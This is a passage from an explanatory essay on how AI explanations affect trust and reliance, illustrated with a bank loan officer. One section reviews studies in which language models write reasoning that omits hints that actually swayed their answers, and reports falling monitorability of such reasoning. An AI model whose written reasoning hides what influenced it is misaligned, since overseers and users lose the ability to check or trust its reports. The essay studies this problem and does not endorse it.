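It also treats the two rates as fixed, although a developer can influence them. If a company tries several explanation methods and keeps the one that users find most convincing, sensible-looking explanations of wrong outputs may become more common. An officer who suspects this should give the explanations less weight, which is how the formula would account for Liao and Sundar's concern about truthfulness.

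Social cues create a further difficulty because several may come from the same source. Suppose the officer sees the developer's accuracy figure, a certification label and a colleague's praise, and each seems to double the odds that an output is right. If the three were independent, her estimate should rise from 0.70 to 0.95. But if the label and the praise both derive from the developer's figure, she has only one piece of evidence, and her estimate should be 0.82. The formula can account for this if she knows where the cues came from, but she often doesn't, for reasons the TrAM describes in its account of how cues spread.

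A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. An estimate of 0.7 could come from thousands of tested applications or from a vague impression. The TrAM distinguishes requirements that the AI fails from those the user is uncertain about, which call for a different response. An officer should avoid relying on a model that she knows is unfair, but should look for more information about one whose fairness nobody has tested.

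The verbal models do not specify how much a belief should change. Schlicker and colleagues ask users to weigh cues appropriately, and Liao and Sundar rate cues as low, medium or high, but neither approach could distinguish a justified rise to 0.76 from an excessive one to 0.90. Bisconti and colleagues connect lower uncertainty with greater trust, but an explanation can also lower uncertainty by making the officer nearly certain that a recommendation is wrong.

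A bank could also estimate the two rates. It could show officers the explanations of past recommendations without the outcomes, ask which looked sensible, and compare the answers for recommendations that turned out right and wrong. The comparison would cover only the loans that the bank granted, but it would give officers a better basis for judging explanations than how convincing they look.

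## When an explanation is untrue or cannot be understood

An officer who judges explanations by how convincing they look is judging their plausibility. In 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness to the process that produced the output. Suppose the credit model refuses an applicant because of her postcode. An explanation that cites her low income would be plausible but unfaithful, while one that cites her postcode would be faithful, although the officer might find it absurd.

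The officer can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but can rarely tell whether it is faithful. An explanation may predict the model's decisions well and still be unfaithful. For example, if nearly everyone in certain postcodes has a low income, a simple rule about income could reproduce most decisions of a model that uses only postcodes.

Explanations that are untrue or cannot be understood are a problem for any theory in which explanations support trust. Intrinsic trust, for example, depends on the model's actual reasoning, so the officer has no basis for it if the explanation misrepresents that reasoning or if she cannot follow the explanation.

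### Explanations without content

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues tested whether a reason needs any content to persuade people. A researcher asked people using a library copier if they could go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, and 94% agreed if the researcher said they were in a rush. 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which was already obvious.

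Reasons like this are called placebic because they have the form of an explanation but convey no information. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people used a mock-up of a phone app to plan a diet for a fictional mother who likes salad least of all foods, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, another saw real ones, and a third saw placebic ones, such as a message that the app needed certain details because the algorithm required them.

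| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebic explanations seem to have worked about as well as the real ones. But the groups were very small, every participant had a background in IT, and Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests. If explanations had no effect on the choice of meal, a gap as large as 0 versus 4 would occur about 9% of the time. The placebic message about the salad also had some content, since it included a promise of the best result from the recommended meal. The four participants who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother.

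Any trust the placebic messages produced was unwarranted under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, because a developer could attach the same words to a useless algorithm.

A larger study supports part of this finding. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best age for claiming a US Social Security pension in invented cases. During practice, everyone saw the correct ages. One group also saw placebic explanations, for instance that the best age would bring the most benefits. Another saw "actionable" ones, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. Yet the two groups that saw explanations were about equally satisfied with the AI.

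Shymanski and colleagues measured satisfaction instead of trust, so their study is not a replication. Their explanations also taught people about pensions, and participants did not have to decide whether the AI was right. Placebic explanations did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice session than no explanations did, so an empty explanation may not always please users.

Users may also fail to notice that a detailed explanation is false. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) had 80 people guess whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. They could change their answers after seeing the predictions of a simulated AI, which was right half the time. Half of the participants also saw a "bogus" explanation, which ChatGPT had written around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

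In both groups, participants switched to the AI's answer in only about 8% of the cases where it disagreed with them. Those who saw explanations reported slightly more trust, but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, and the study found no statistically significant differences. Some explanations mentioned the singer's delivery, even though the AI had supposedly been given only the artist, the country and the lyrics, and no participant pointed this out.

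Explanations can also lead people to trust a model too little. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Making explanations more faithful could therefore lower users' trust in a good model if it reasons in ways that people find strange.

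### Explanations with a guarantee

One way to avoid untrue explanations is to accept only those that a computer can prove. *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2022) defines an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the model's output, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, so that removing any feature from it would break the guarantee.

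Let κ be the model, v the applicant's feature values and c the model's output for this applicant. A set of features X is an explanation, which they call an abductive explanation, if

for every possible applicant x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c

and no smaller set within X has the same property.

Suppose a credit model approves an application when "x1 and (x2 or x3)" is true. Here x1 means that the applicant has a steady income, x2 that she owns a home, and x3 that she has a guarantor. An applicant with an income and a home but no guarantor has the values (1, 1, 0), and the model approves her. We find the explanation by starting with all three features and testing whether each one can be left free.

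| Feature left free | Features held fixed | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 0 | Yes, if x1 = 0 | Keep x1 |
| x2 | x1 = 1, x3 = 0 | Yes, if x2 = 0 | Keep x2 |
| x3 | x1 = 1, x2 = 1 | No | Drop x3 |

The explanation is x1 and x2: the model approves anyone who has a steady income and owns a home, with or without a guarantor.

The same method can be used to find what would have changed the decision. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values would have to change for the output to change. In this case, losing either the income or the home would be enough.

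A decision can have several abductive explanations. If the applicant also had a guarantor, her values would be (1, 1, 1), and "income and home" and "income and guarantor" would each guarantee approval. An officer who saw only one of these explanations might wrongly conclude that the feature missing from it was irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev contrast such explanations with those of LIME, SHAP (another feature attribution method) and Anchors, which gives a set of features as the reason for an output. They imagine two friends who apply to the same bank. The bank approves one and refuses the other, but its AI gives both the same reason, that their age is between 30 and 45 and their income between 50,000 and 70,000. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that other studies found this fault in up to 99.7% of explanations for some datasets and models.

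That figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how common the fault usually is. The criticism also applies better to Anchors than to LIME or SHAP, which list how much each feature counted without implying that the top few are enough to determine the result. But an officer could easily read the list that way, and the friends' story shows why that would be a mistake.

Inherently interpretable models can give explanations that are faithful but longer than necessary. Someone can explain a decision tree's output by reading off the path that led to it, but the path may include conditions that made no difference. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments in which more than 80% of the paths in some trees contained such conditions.

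### The cost and limits of a guarantee

Proving that an explanation is correct can take a lot of computing. The number of tests grows only in proportion to the number of features, but each test covers every combination of values for the features left free. Thirty free yes-or-no features have over a billion combinations. A program called an automated reasoner avoids trying them all by searching a logical description of the model for a counterexample. The bank therefore needs access to the model's internals, which it may not have if it bought the model from another company.

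How hard it is to compute an explanation that is guaranteed to be correct depends on the type of model. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reported in 2022 that efficient methods existed for decision trees and some simple statistical classifiers. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the problem is hard in theory, but programs often solved it faster than Anchors, a method whose explanations have no such guarantee, produced an explanation. For neural networks, only small examples could be handled.

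Researchers have since made some progress with neural networks. *FAME* (2026) produced explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image-recognition network, trained on the small pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Because exact methods are impractical for a network of this size, *FAME* uses a simplified description of the network. The resulting explanations keep their guarantee but may include more features than necessary. *FAME* also provides a way to measure how far they could be from the true minimum.

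For images, even a perfect guarantee may mean little to a user, because the features are individual pixels. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) tries to solve this by adapting the method to networks that compare an image with learned examples. A doctor could understand "this area resembles that earlier case" more easily than a list of pixels.

Proven explanations can also be too long for people to use. Researchers have proposed shorter ones that guarantee the output with high probability instead of certainty, but these are also hard to compute for most models. The definition also covers every combination of values, including impossible ones, so an explanation might include an applicant's age only to rule out a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

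More importantly, a guarantee about the output doesn't show that the output is correct. In the example, the proof shows that the model approves everyone with a steady income and a home, but not that these people repay their loans. If the model had learned to refuse everyone from one postcode, the postcode could be a valid explanation for a refusal even though the refusal was a bad decision.

The guarantee is more directly useful for contracts about how the model treats people. If the explanation of a refusal doesn't include gender, the model would still have refused the applicant if only her gender had been different. The bank could rely on this without knowing whether the refusal was wise, but it would still have to check whether features such as postcode or occupation stand in for gender.

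These explanations are also only partly faithful in the sense used here, because they describe the model's behaviour exactly but not the process that produced it. They depend on which inputs lead to which outputs, so two models that always give the same outputs have the same explanations, even if they compute those outputs differently.

### The written reasoning of language models

Language models present the opposite case, since nothing guarantees that their written reasoning is faithful. Researchers often test this by asking a model a question, then asking it again with a hint that favours a particular answer, such as a remark that the user thinks that answer is correct. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

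*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) summarises two early results, both from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models can write reasoning that justifies an answer they took from a superficial cue in the prompt. Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and found that models could still reach the correct answer. In such cases, the answer apparently did not depend on the written reasoning.

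Later studies tested reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a faithfulness rate of 25% and DeepSeek-R1 a rate of 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *Lie to Me* tested 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates from the two studies are only roughly comparable unless both used the same questions and hints.

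*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, without planted hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked the reverse, giving a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful, but not entirely.

Newer models also may not be easier to check. According to *Lie to Me*, a model can appear faithful but still lack a separate property, monitorability, if its reasoning leaves out important factors. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, had become less monitorable.

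If a model's reasoning rarely mentions an improper influence, the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that there was none. Suppose, for illustration, that a note from a branch manager improperly influences 20% of a language model's loan recommendations, and that the model's reasoning never mentions the note unless it had an influence. If the reasoning mentions the note in 25% of the influenced cases, a recommendation whose reasoning doesn't mention it still has a 16% chance of having been influenced. If the reasoning mentions the note in 90% of those cases, the chance falls to about 2%.

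Even these tests don't measure faithfulness completely. A model's explanation may mention the hint and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* also cites Parcalabescu and Frank, who argue that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not what happens inside the model.

### How people respond to written reasoning

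*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether different kinds of written explanation help people recognise wrong answers. High-school graduates judged whether an AI's answers to science and mathematics problems were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Most of them could not solve the problems themselves, and the AI was right on half of them. Each group of 25 participants saw one kind of explanation.

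The table gives their results. The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Palod and colleagues report.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
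| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgments as those who saw arguments for and against. Full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only 2. These figures don't support the sharp contrast Palod and colleagues draw when they conclude that full reasoning is persuasive but not informative, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw both sides did accept fewer wrong answers, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

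The summaries matter most for ordinary users, because the leading AI companies show them a summary instead of the full reasoning. Summarizing is another step at which an explanation can become unfaithful, and in this experiment the summaries helped very little.

People may recognise some unfaithful explanations if they can compare them. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), participants ranked responses to a headline-writing task and reported less trust when researchers had told the model to lie about its reasoning. Palod and colleagues note that this difference disappeared when people saw only one response, as they normally do.

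This leaves little basis for intrinsic trust in a language model. The officer may understand the written reasoning and agree with every step, but without separate evidence, she doesn't know whether it is faithful to the model's actual reasoning.

An unfaithful argument can still be a good one. Suppose the model recommends refusing a loan and writes that debt payments take up 70% of the applicant's income. If the officer checks the figures and they are right, she has a good reason to refuse the loan, whatever led the model to its recommendation. But she hasn't learned how the model will treat the next applicant, so to trust the model she would have to rely on its tested record.

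### Explanation as a search

A faithful explanation is still useless to someone who cannot connect it with anything she knows. In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) use a mathematical model to argue that explanations can fail in this way even under ideal conditions. They represent the knowledge of each person or AI as a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. To explain a new concept, the explainer has to find a concept that both sides share and show how it leads to the new one.

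The model assumes that:

- both sides are honest, want the explanation to succeed and communicate perfectly;
- the explainer knows N_R concepts and shares N_K of them with the user, but neither side knows which ones;
- every concept in the explainer's network has a direct link to every other;
- the explainer tries one concept at a time, and the user accepts the explanation as soon as a shared concept comes up;
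- success brings a fixed benefit, but each attempt has a cost.

The explainer is in effect drawing concepts at random without replacement. The expected number of attempts until one succeeds is:

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

The following table applies the formula to invented numbers.

| Concepts the explainer knows | Concepts shared with the user | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 150 |
| 300 | 10 | 27 |
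| 300 | 30 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 10 | 273 |
| 3,000 | 100 | 30 |

A little more common knowledge helps a lot when there is hardly any to begin with. The fourth row shows why a more knowledgeable explainer may do worse. If an expert shares the same ten concepts with the user but knows ten times as much, she has far more unhelpful places to start an explanation.

Neither side knows how much they share, so each failed attempt also makes them less optimistic. If they first consider every amount of overlap equally likely, they give the first attempt a 1 in 2 chance of success. After one failure the chance is about 1 in 3, and after eight it is 1 in 10. Truong and colleagues conclude that the two sides should stop when the expected benefit of another attempt falls below its cost. They may therefore give up even though a shared concept exists.

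Truong and colleagues also simulated an explainer who has 300 concepts and expects to share about ten of them with the listener. When the explainer was fairly sure of this estimate, with a variance half as large as the mean, the expected benefit of another attempt rose at first and then declined. When the variance was equal to the mean or larger, the benefit fell from the start. Confidence that they share some concepts therefore helps people keep trying long enough to find them.

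The stopping rule is too cautious in some cases because it is based only on the next attempt. Suppose both sides know that they share exactly ten of 300 concepts, and each attempt uses up 3.5% of the benefit. The first attempt has a 3.3% chance of success, so under the rule they would not start. But they would need 27 attempts on average, which would use up about 95% of the benefit, so starting would be worthwhile.

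### Whether explanation has to fail

Truong and colleagues conclude from this model that people may always need trust to use complex AI, because explanation will sometimes fail however good the techniques become. They consider trust an inferior substitute for explanation, since a user who accepts an output without understanding it cannot adapt it or apply it elsewhere. They also warn that language models can gain users' trust with convincing but false explanations, and that users may then stop asking for real ones.

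The model shows that explanation can fail, but not that it usually will. Truong and colleagues present the fully linked network as the most favourable case, because real knowledge has fewer links and is harder to search. But their explainer makes the task harder than it needs to be, because she never asks the user what he knows and is as likely to begin with an obscure technical term as with an everyday idea. A teacher who began with the everyday idea would need far fewer attempts.

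The disadvantage of greater knowledge also depends on a fixed overlap. In the last row of the table, the explainer knows and shares ten times as much, and needs about 30 attempts instead of 27. A language model trained on a wide range of human writing probably shares many more concepts with an officer than a specialised program does, so its greater knowledge need not make it harder to understand, although its explanations may be less faithful.

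A user does not have to trust an AI when explanation fails. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that she can reject the output. She can also test the AI, and they recommend that developers build a verified record of its reliability in particular fields.

The more basic difficulty is that the network model has one target, which the explainer either reaches or doesn't. An officer rarely needs to understand a whole credit model. If the contract is that the credit model will not penalise self-employed people, she needs to know how it uses employment status, and a fairly coarse explanation could tell her this. In the network model, a simpler target like this may be much closer to what she already knows.

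One of Truong and colleagues' own examples suggests the same. In it, an engineer has to explain a random forest to a doctor. Rather than start with the mathematics, the engineer would do better to compare the forest's many decision trees to several doctors consulted for a second opinion. This comparison leaves out almost everything about how the trees work, but it would still help the doctor understand why the forest might be more reliable than a single tree. It would not show whether the forest is reliable for her patients.

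Abductive explanations can also be usefully coarse. "Income and home ownership guarantee approval" omits all of the model's calculations, uses only concepts the officer knows, and is certain to be true of the model's behaviour. That may be all she needs for a contract about behaviour.

Whether a coarse explanation is enough depends on what it leaves out. "The model mainly uses income and debts" may be true and easy to understand, and could satisfy an officer who wants to know whether the model uses sensible information. But if the model also gave a little weight to postcodes, the explanation would mislead her about equal treatment. Someone who understands the model has to decide whether an omission is harmless for the contract in question, and the officer has to trust that person's judgement.

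Some contracts may have no adequate coarse explanation. If a model is accurate because it combines hundreds of weak patterns, none of which means much by itself, a short summary can't show the officer why it is accurate. Truong and colleagues' conclusion is most convincing here, where she can only test the model, rely on someone else's tests or decide not to use it.

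## How explanations change the decision to rely

A loan officer who cannot understand the credit model still has to decide whether to follow it on each application. Some researchers treat reliance as a choice under uncertainty, without asking about her attitude to the model. Each option has some chance of being right and a payoff if it is. On this approach, an explanation is useful if it leads to better choices, whether or not it changes anyone's trust.

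### Relying at the wrong rate or on the wrong cases

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by whether the AI was right, leads to contradictions. If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on it too little. Yet researchers who count the mistakes in such experiments often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that people rely on it too much.

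Fok and Weld (2023) use a loan example in *In Search of Verifiability* to show another problem. An AI makes the same recommendation for two identical applications, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, an officer who followed both recommendations relied on the AI appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she had no way to tell the applications apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge her strategy, and call her reliance appropriate if she follows the AI whenever it is more likely than she is to be right, given what she knows at the time.

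Guo and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. They consider only cases where the person and the AI disagree, since otherwise there is nothing to choose between. Let y^H be the person's own answer before she sees the AI's, y^AI the AI's answer, and a her final decision. Her reliance level is:

γ = P(a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H)

They compare her with a rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. The comparison uses four expected payoffs:

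- R, the rational benchmark, is what the rational decision-maker achieves.
- R∅, the rational baseline, is the payoff from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- R^m(γ) is the best possible payoff for someone who follows the AI at rate γ but picks the ideal cases in which to do so.
- B is what people actually achieve.

The difference Δ = R − R∅ is the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case. Guo and colleagues express two losses as shares of it:

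reliance loss = (R − R^m(γ)) / Δ

discrimination loss = (R^m(γ) − B) / Δ

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

In an invented example, an officer and a credit model disagree about 100 applications, so exactly one of them is right each time. The model is right about 48 of the 60 salaried applicants and 12 of the 40 self-employed ones. Always following the model gives the baseline of 60 right decisions. The rational decision-maker follows it only for the salaried applicants and gets 76 right, so Δ is 16. The table compares this result with the results of three officers who cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones within either group.

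| | Follows the model on salaried (of 60) | Follows the model on self-employed (of 40) | Right decisions | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational decision-maker | 60 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| Officer A | 50 | 10 | 66 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Officer B | 60 | 20 | 68 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Officer C | 50 | 30 | 58 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Officer A follows the model at the ideal rate of 60%, so advice to trust it more or less would not help her. She needs to learn that it does badly on self-employed applicants. Officer B follows the model too often, at 80%, but chooses which recommendations to follow as well as anyone could at that rate. Officer C has both problems, and her losses add up to more than 1 because she would do better by always following the model. Even the rational decision-maker follows 12 wrong recommendations, which would count as overreliance if each case were judged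 separately.

### What the two losses show in experiments

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues (2021) gave people law school admission test questions and advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. If this is typical, explanations that only make people more cautious will improve their performance very little.

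In the second experiment, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this that, in every condition, participants would have done better by always following it. Even the rational decision-maker would have gained very little from considering participants' opinions as well as the AI's, so this experiment can hardly show whether explanations help people combine their judgement with an AI's. However, telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting the words that influenced its prediction.

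In the third study, Fogliato and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a smaller reliance loss but a slightly larger discrimination loss.

The size of the discrimination losses depends on how well the rational decision-maker is assumed to perform. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues estimated this benchmark from the experimental data, which in effect lets the rational decision-maker see the right answer to each question in advance and can exaggerate how much people lost. They report that a more cautious estimate, which groups similar cases together, supported the same conclusions. Their framework also assumes that people choose between two answers, so it doesn't suit a decision such as setting an interest rate, where an officer might settle on a figure between her own and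 the model's.

The distinction also helps interpret newer experiments on language models. In the study by Palod and colleagues, seeing a model's full reasoning raised participants' acceptance of right answers much more than of wrong ones, so they became both more willing to accept answers and better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Calculating the two losses would also require knowing what each participant would have answered without the AI.

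### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, ask what an explanation could add to such a decision. Let X be the facts about a case that the decision-maker can see, including everything the model uses. Ŷ is the model's prediction, and Z is an explanation that software computes from the model's input and its prediction. An ideal reasoner knows exactly how all of these relate to the outcome. Her expected payoff is then the same with the explanation as without it:

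R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

The explanation depends only on information she already has, so it adds nothing new about whether the applicant will repay. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information without adding to it cannot improve an ideal reasoner's decisions.

By the same argument, the prediction is also useless to her, because the model computed it from facts she can see. The result is therefore less damaging to explanations than it sounds, since someone who doesn't need the model doesn't need explanations of it either. It shows that the benefits of explanations must come from the limits of real people. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call these limits irrationality, although most people would not call an officer irrational for failing to calculate every applicant's exact risk.

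This is consistent with the Bayesian example in which a sensible explanation justified a small increase in confidence. The officer knew the model's overall accuracy but not its accuracy for each combination of facts, so she learned something from the explanation that she had not worked out. The result also doesn't apply to explanations that add new information, such as a document the officer has not seen.

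Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe how explanations might affect three kinds of imperfect reasoner:

- **Misinformed:** she gets only a blurred impression of the facts. An explanation helps if she can learn more easily what it implies about the outcome than what the facts themselves imply.
- **Misoptimizing:** she knows what the evidence means but chooses badly, perhaps because she lacks time. An explanation may help her judge whether the prediction is right, for example by showing whether the model relied on the facts she would have used.
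- **Uninformed:** she has no idea how the facts or the predictions relate to outcomes. An explanation is no use to her unless it directly states something like the probability that the prediction is right.

A new employee with no lending experience would be in the third position. She could use the statement "the model is right about 70% of applicants like this one", but a list of influential features would mean nothing to her.

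An experienced officer may also have information that the model lacks. Suppose an applicant tells her he has just signed a large contract, and the explanation shows that the model refused him mainly because of last year's low income. The explanation shows her where her own knowledge matters, although it doesn't show whether he will repay. *Explanations are a Means to an End* counts this as information about the case that the explanation helps a person "unlock". *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), a work of philosophy, similarly holds that a model of an explanation must represent both what the listener knows and the decisions he faces.

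### How much an explanation could help

Guo, Ustun and Hullman propose estimating how much an explanation could improve decisions before testing it on people. R∅ denotes the best payoff possible without information about individual cases, for example from approving every applicant. A^H denotes the decisions people make without the explanation.

| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
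| Theoretic value | R(X) − R∅ | The most anyone could gain by using the facts of each case |
| Human-complementary value | R(X) − R(A^H) | How much of this an ideal reasoner could not already get from people's own decisions |
| Behavioural value | B with the explanation − B without it | How much the explanation improves people's decisions in an experiment |

Suppose that approving everyone is right 70% of the time, an ideal reasoner who knows the officers' decisions is right 80% of the time, and one who knows all the facts is right 85% of the time. The theoretic value is 15 percentage points, but knowing the officers' decisions already provides 10 of them, leaving 5. An experimental gain of 1 point is less disappointing when compared with 5 points than with 15.

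The theoretic value is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the task. If knowing the facts of each case is hardly better than approving everyone, no explanation of those facts can help much either, unless people do worse than that baseline without one. In that case, an explanation might help them by more than the theoretic value, but telling them to approve everyone would also help.

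The approach plausibly accounts for one set of earlier results. When people classified product reviews as positive or negative, explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo, Ustun and Hullman found that these explanations added almost no information to what people's own decisions already contained, so researchers could have predicted the failure from a small pilot study without explanations.

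Their account of the hotel reviews is less convincing. Highlighting influential words raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. They attribute this to how little people could tell about the reviews on their own. But highlighting random words, which gives no information about a review, also raised accuracy by 7 points. The AI was much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made participants follow it more often would have improved their results, and this may explain much of the gain.

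Guo, Ustun and Hullman also applied their method to the task of judging whether a language model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described patterns that a tool called a sparse autoencoder had extracted from the model's internal activity. Three such patterns contained nearly all the useful information, but showing them improved accuracy by only 2 points, and showing five improved it by 4. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, made all the judgements, so the experiment shows that this model made poor use of the explanations. People might do better or worse.

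### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they would gain by it. In their view, explanations often fail to reduce overreliance because checking the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task alone, so people accept the AI's answer without checking it.

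They tested this with 731 people recruited online, who had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path through the maze as an explanation. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. Some participants' results counted in more than one of the five studies.

| What the study varied | Participants | Result |
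|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze | 340 | A highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, but had no clear effect in small or medium ones |
| Form of the explanation | 340 | People overrelied less with a highlighted path than with written directions ("left, up, right") |
| How obvious the AI's errors were | 286 | Nobody followed a wrong suggestion when the path changed colour after crossing a wall |
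| Bonus for each correct maze | 114 | People overrelied less for 50 cents than for 1 cent |
| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | They gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for highlighted paths than for written directions |

The fifth study measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and a smaller sum for solving one with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller sum to find where people valued the two options equally. On average, people gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions.

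These results support the idea that overreliance is partly a choice. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also expected explanations to help in medium mazes, but that prediction failed. They suggest that those mazes were not hard enough, though the theory doesn't specify in advance how hard a task must be for explanations to help.

The explanations were also unusually good at revealing errors, because a wrong suggestion always came with a path that went through a wall. Anyone who traced the path would find the error. The change of colour made errors even harder to miss, but only 15 people saw that version. Its results show that people don't follow an AI they know to be wrong. A feature attribution for a loan decision doesn't reveal an error so clearly, and Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to such explanations.

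### When checking is worthwhile

The trade-off between effort and benefit is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, d the chance that checking would reveal the error, L the loss from following a wrong recommendation, and c the cost of checking, in the same units as L. If revealing an error avoids the whole loss, checking is worthwhile when:

c < p × d × L

Suppose the officer faces a 10% chance of error, a loss of 100 and an 80% chance of catching the error. Checking is then worth up to 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8. If checking costs 12, she should follow the model without checking. An explanation that reduces the cost to 5 makes checking rational. The table shows this case and some variations, all with invented figures and a loss of 100.

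| | Chance of error | Chance of catching it | Checking is worth up to | Cost of checking | Should she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 10% | 80% | 8 | 12 | No |
| Explanation | 10% | 80% | 8 | 5 | Yes |
| Explanation that exposes fewer errors | 10% | 40% | 4 | 5 | No |
| Explanation of a more accurate model | 2% | 80% | 1.6 | 5 | No |

Without checking, the officer loses an average of 10 per application. With the explanation in the second row, she spends 5 on checking and still loses 2 from the errors she misses, for a total of 7. The explanation saves her only 3, even though it cuts the cost of checking by 7, because she was not paying for checks before.

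The same explanation can also discourage her from checking. If it convinces her that the chance of error is only 5%, checking seems worth just 4, and she will not spend 5 on it. If the real chance is still 10%, she goes back to losing 10 per application. An empty explanation therefore does harm when it reassures people who would otherwise have checked.

High accuracy has a similar effect, but the officer is right not to check when the model is wrong only 2% of the time, even with the explanation. She will then follow the model whenever it is wrong, which researchers would record as 100% overreliance. Her bank may still want her to check, because it bears the loss from a bad loan while she bears the effort of checking. If a default costs her personally only 20, checking is worth at most 1.6 to her, even in the second row. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced overreliance, and a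 bank could similarly reward careful checking instead of adding explanations.

The calculation leaves out cases where she mistakenly overrides a right answer, although the formula for the accuracy of the AI-user dyad includes them. If checking leads to many such mistakes, it is worth less than calculated here.

### Explanations that let the user verify

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people who make decisions with AI advice only by making it easier to check whether the advice is right. They compare this to a class of mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a way through a large maze takes a long search, but anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it reaches the exit.

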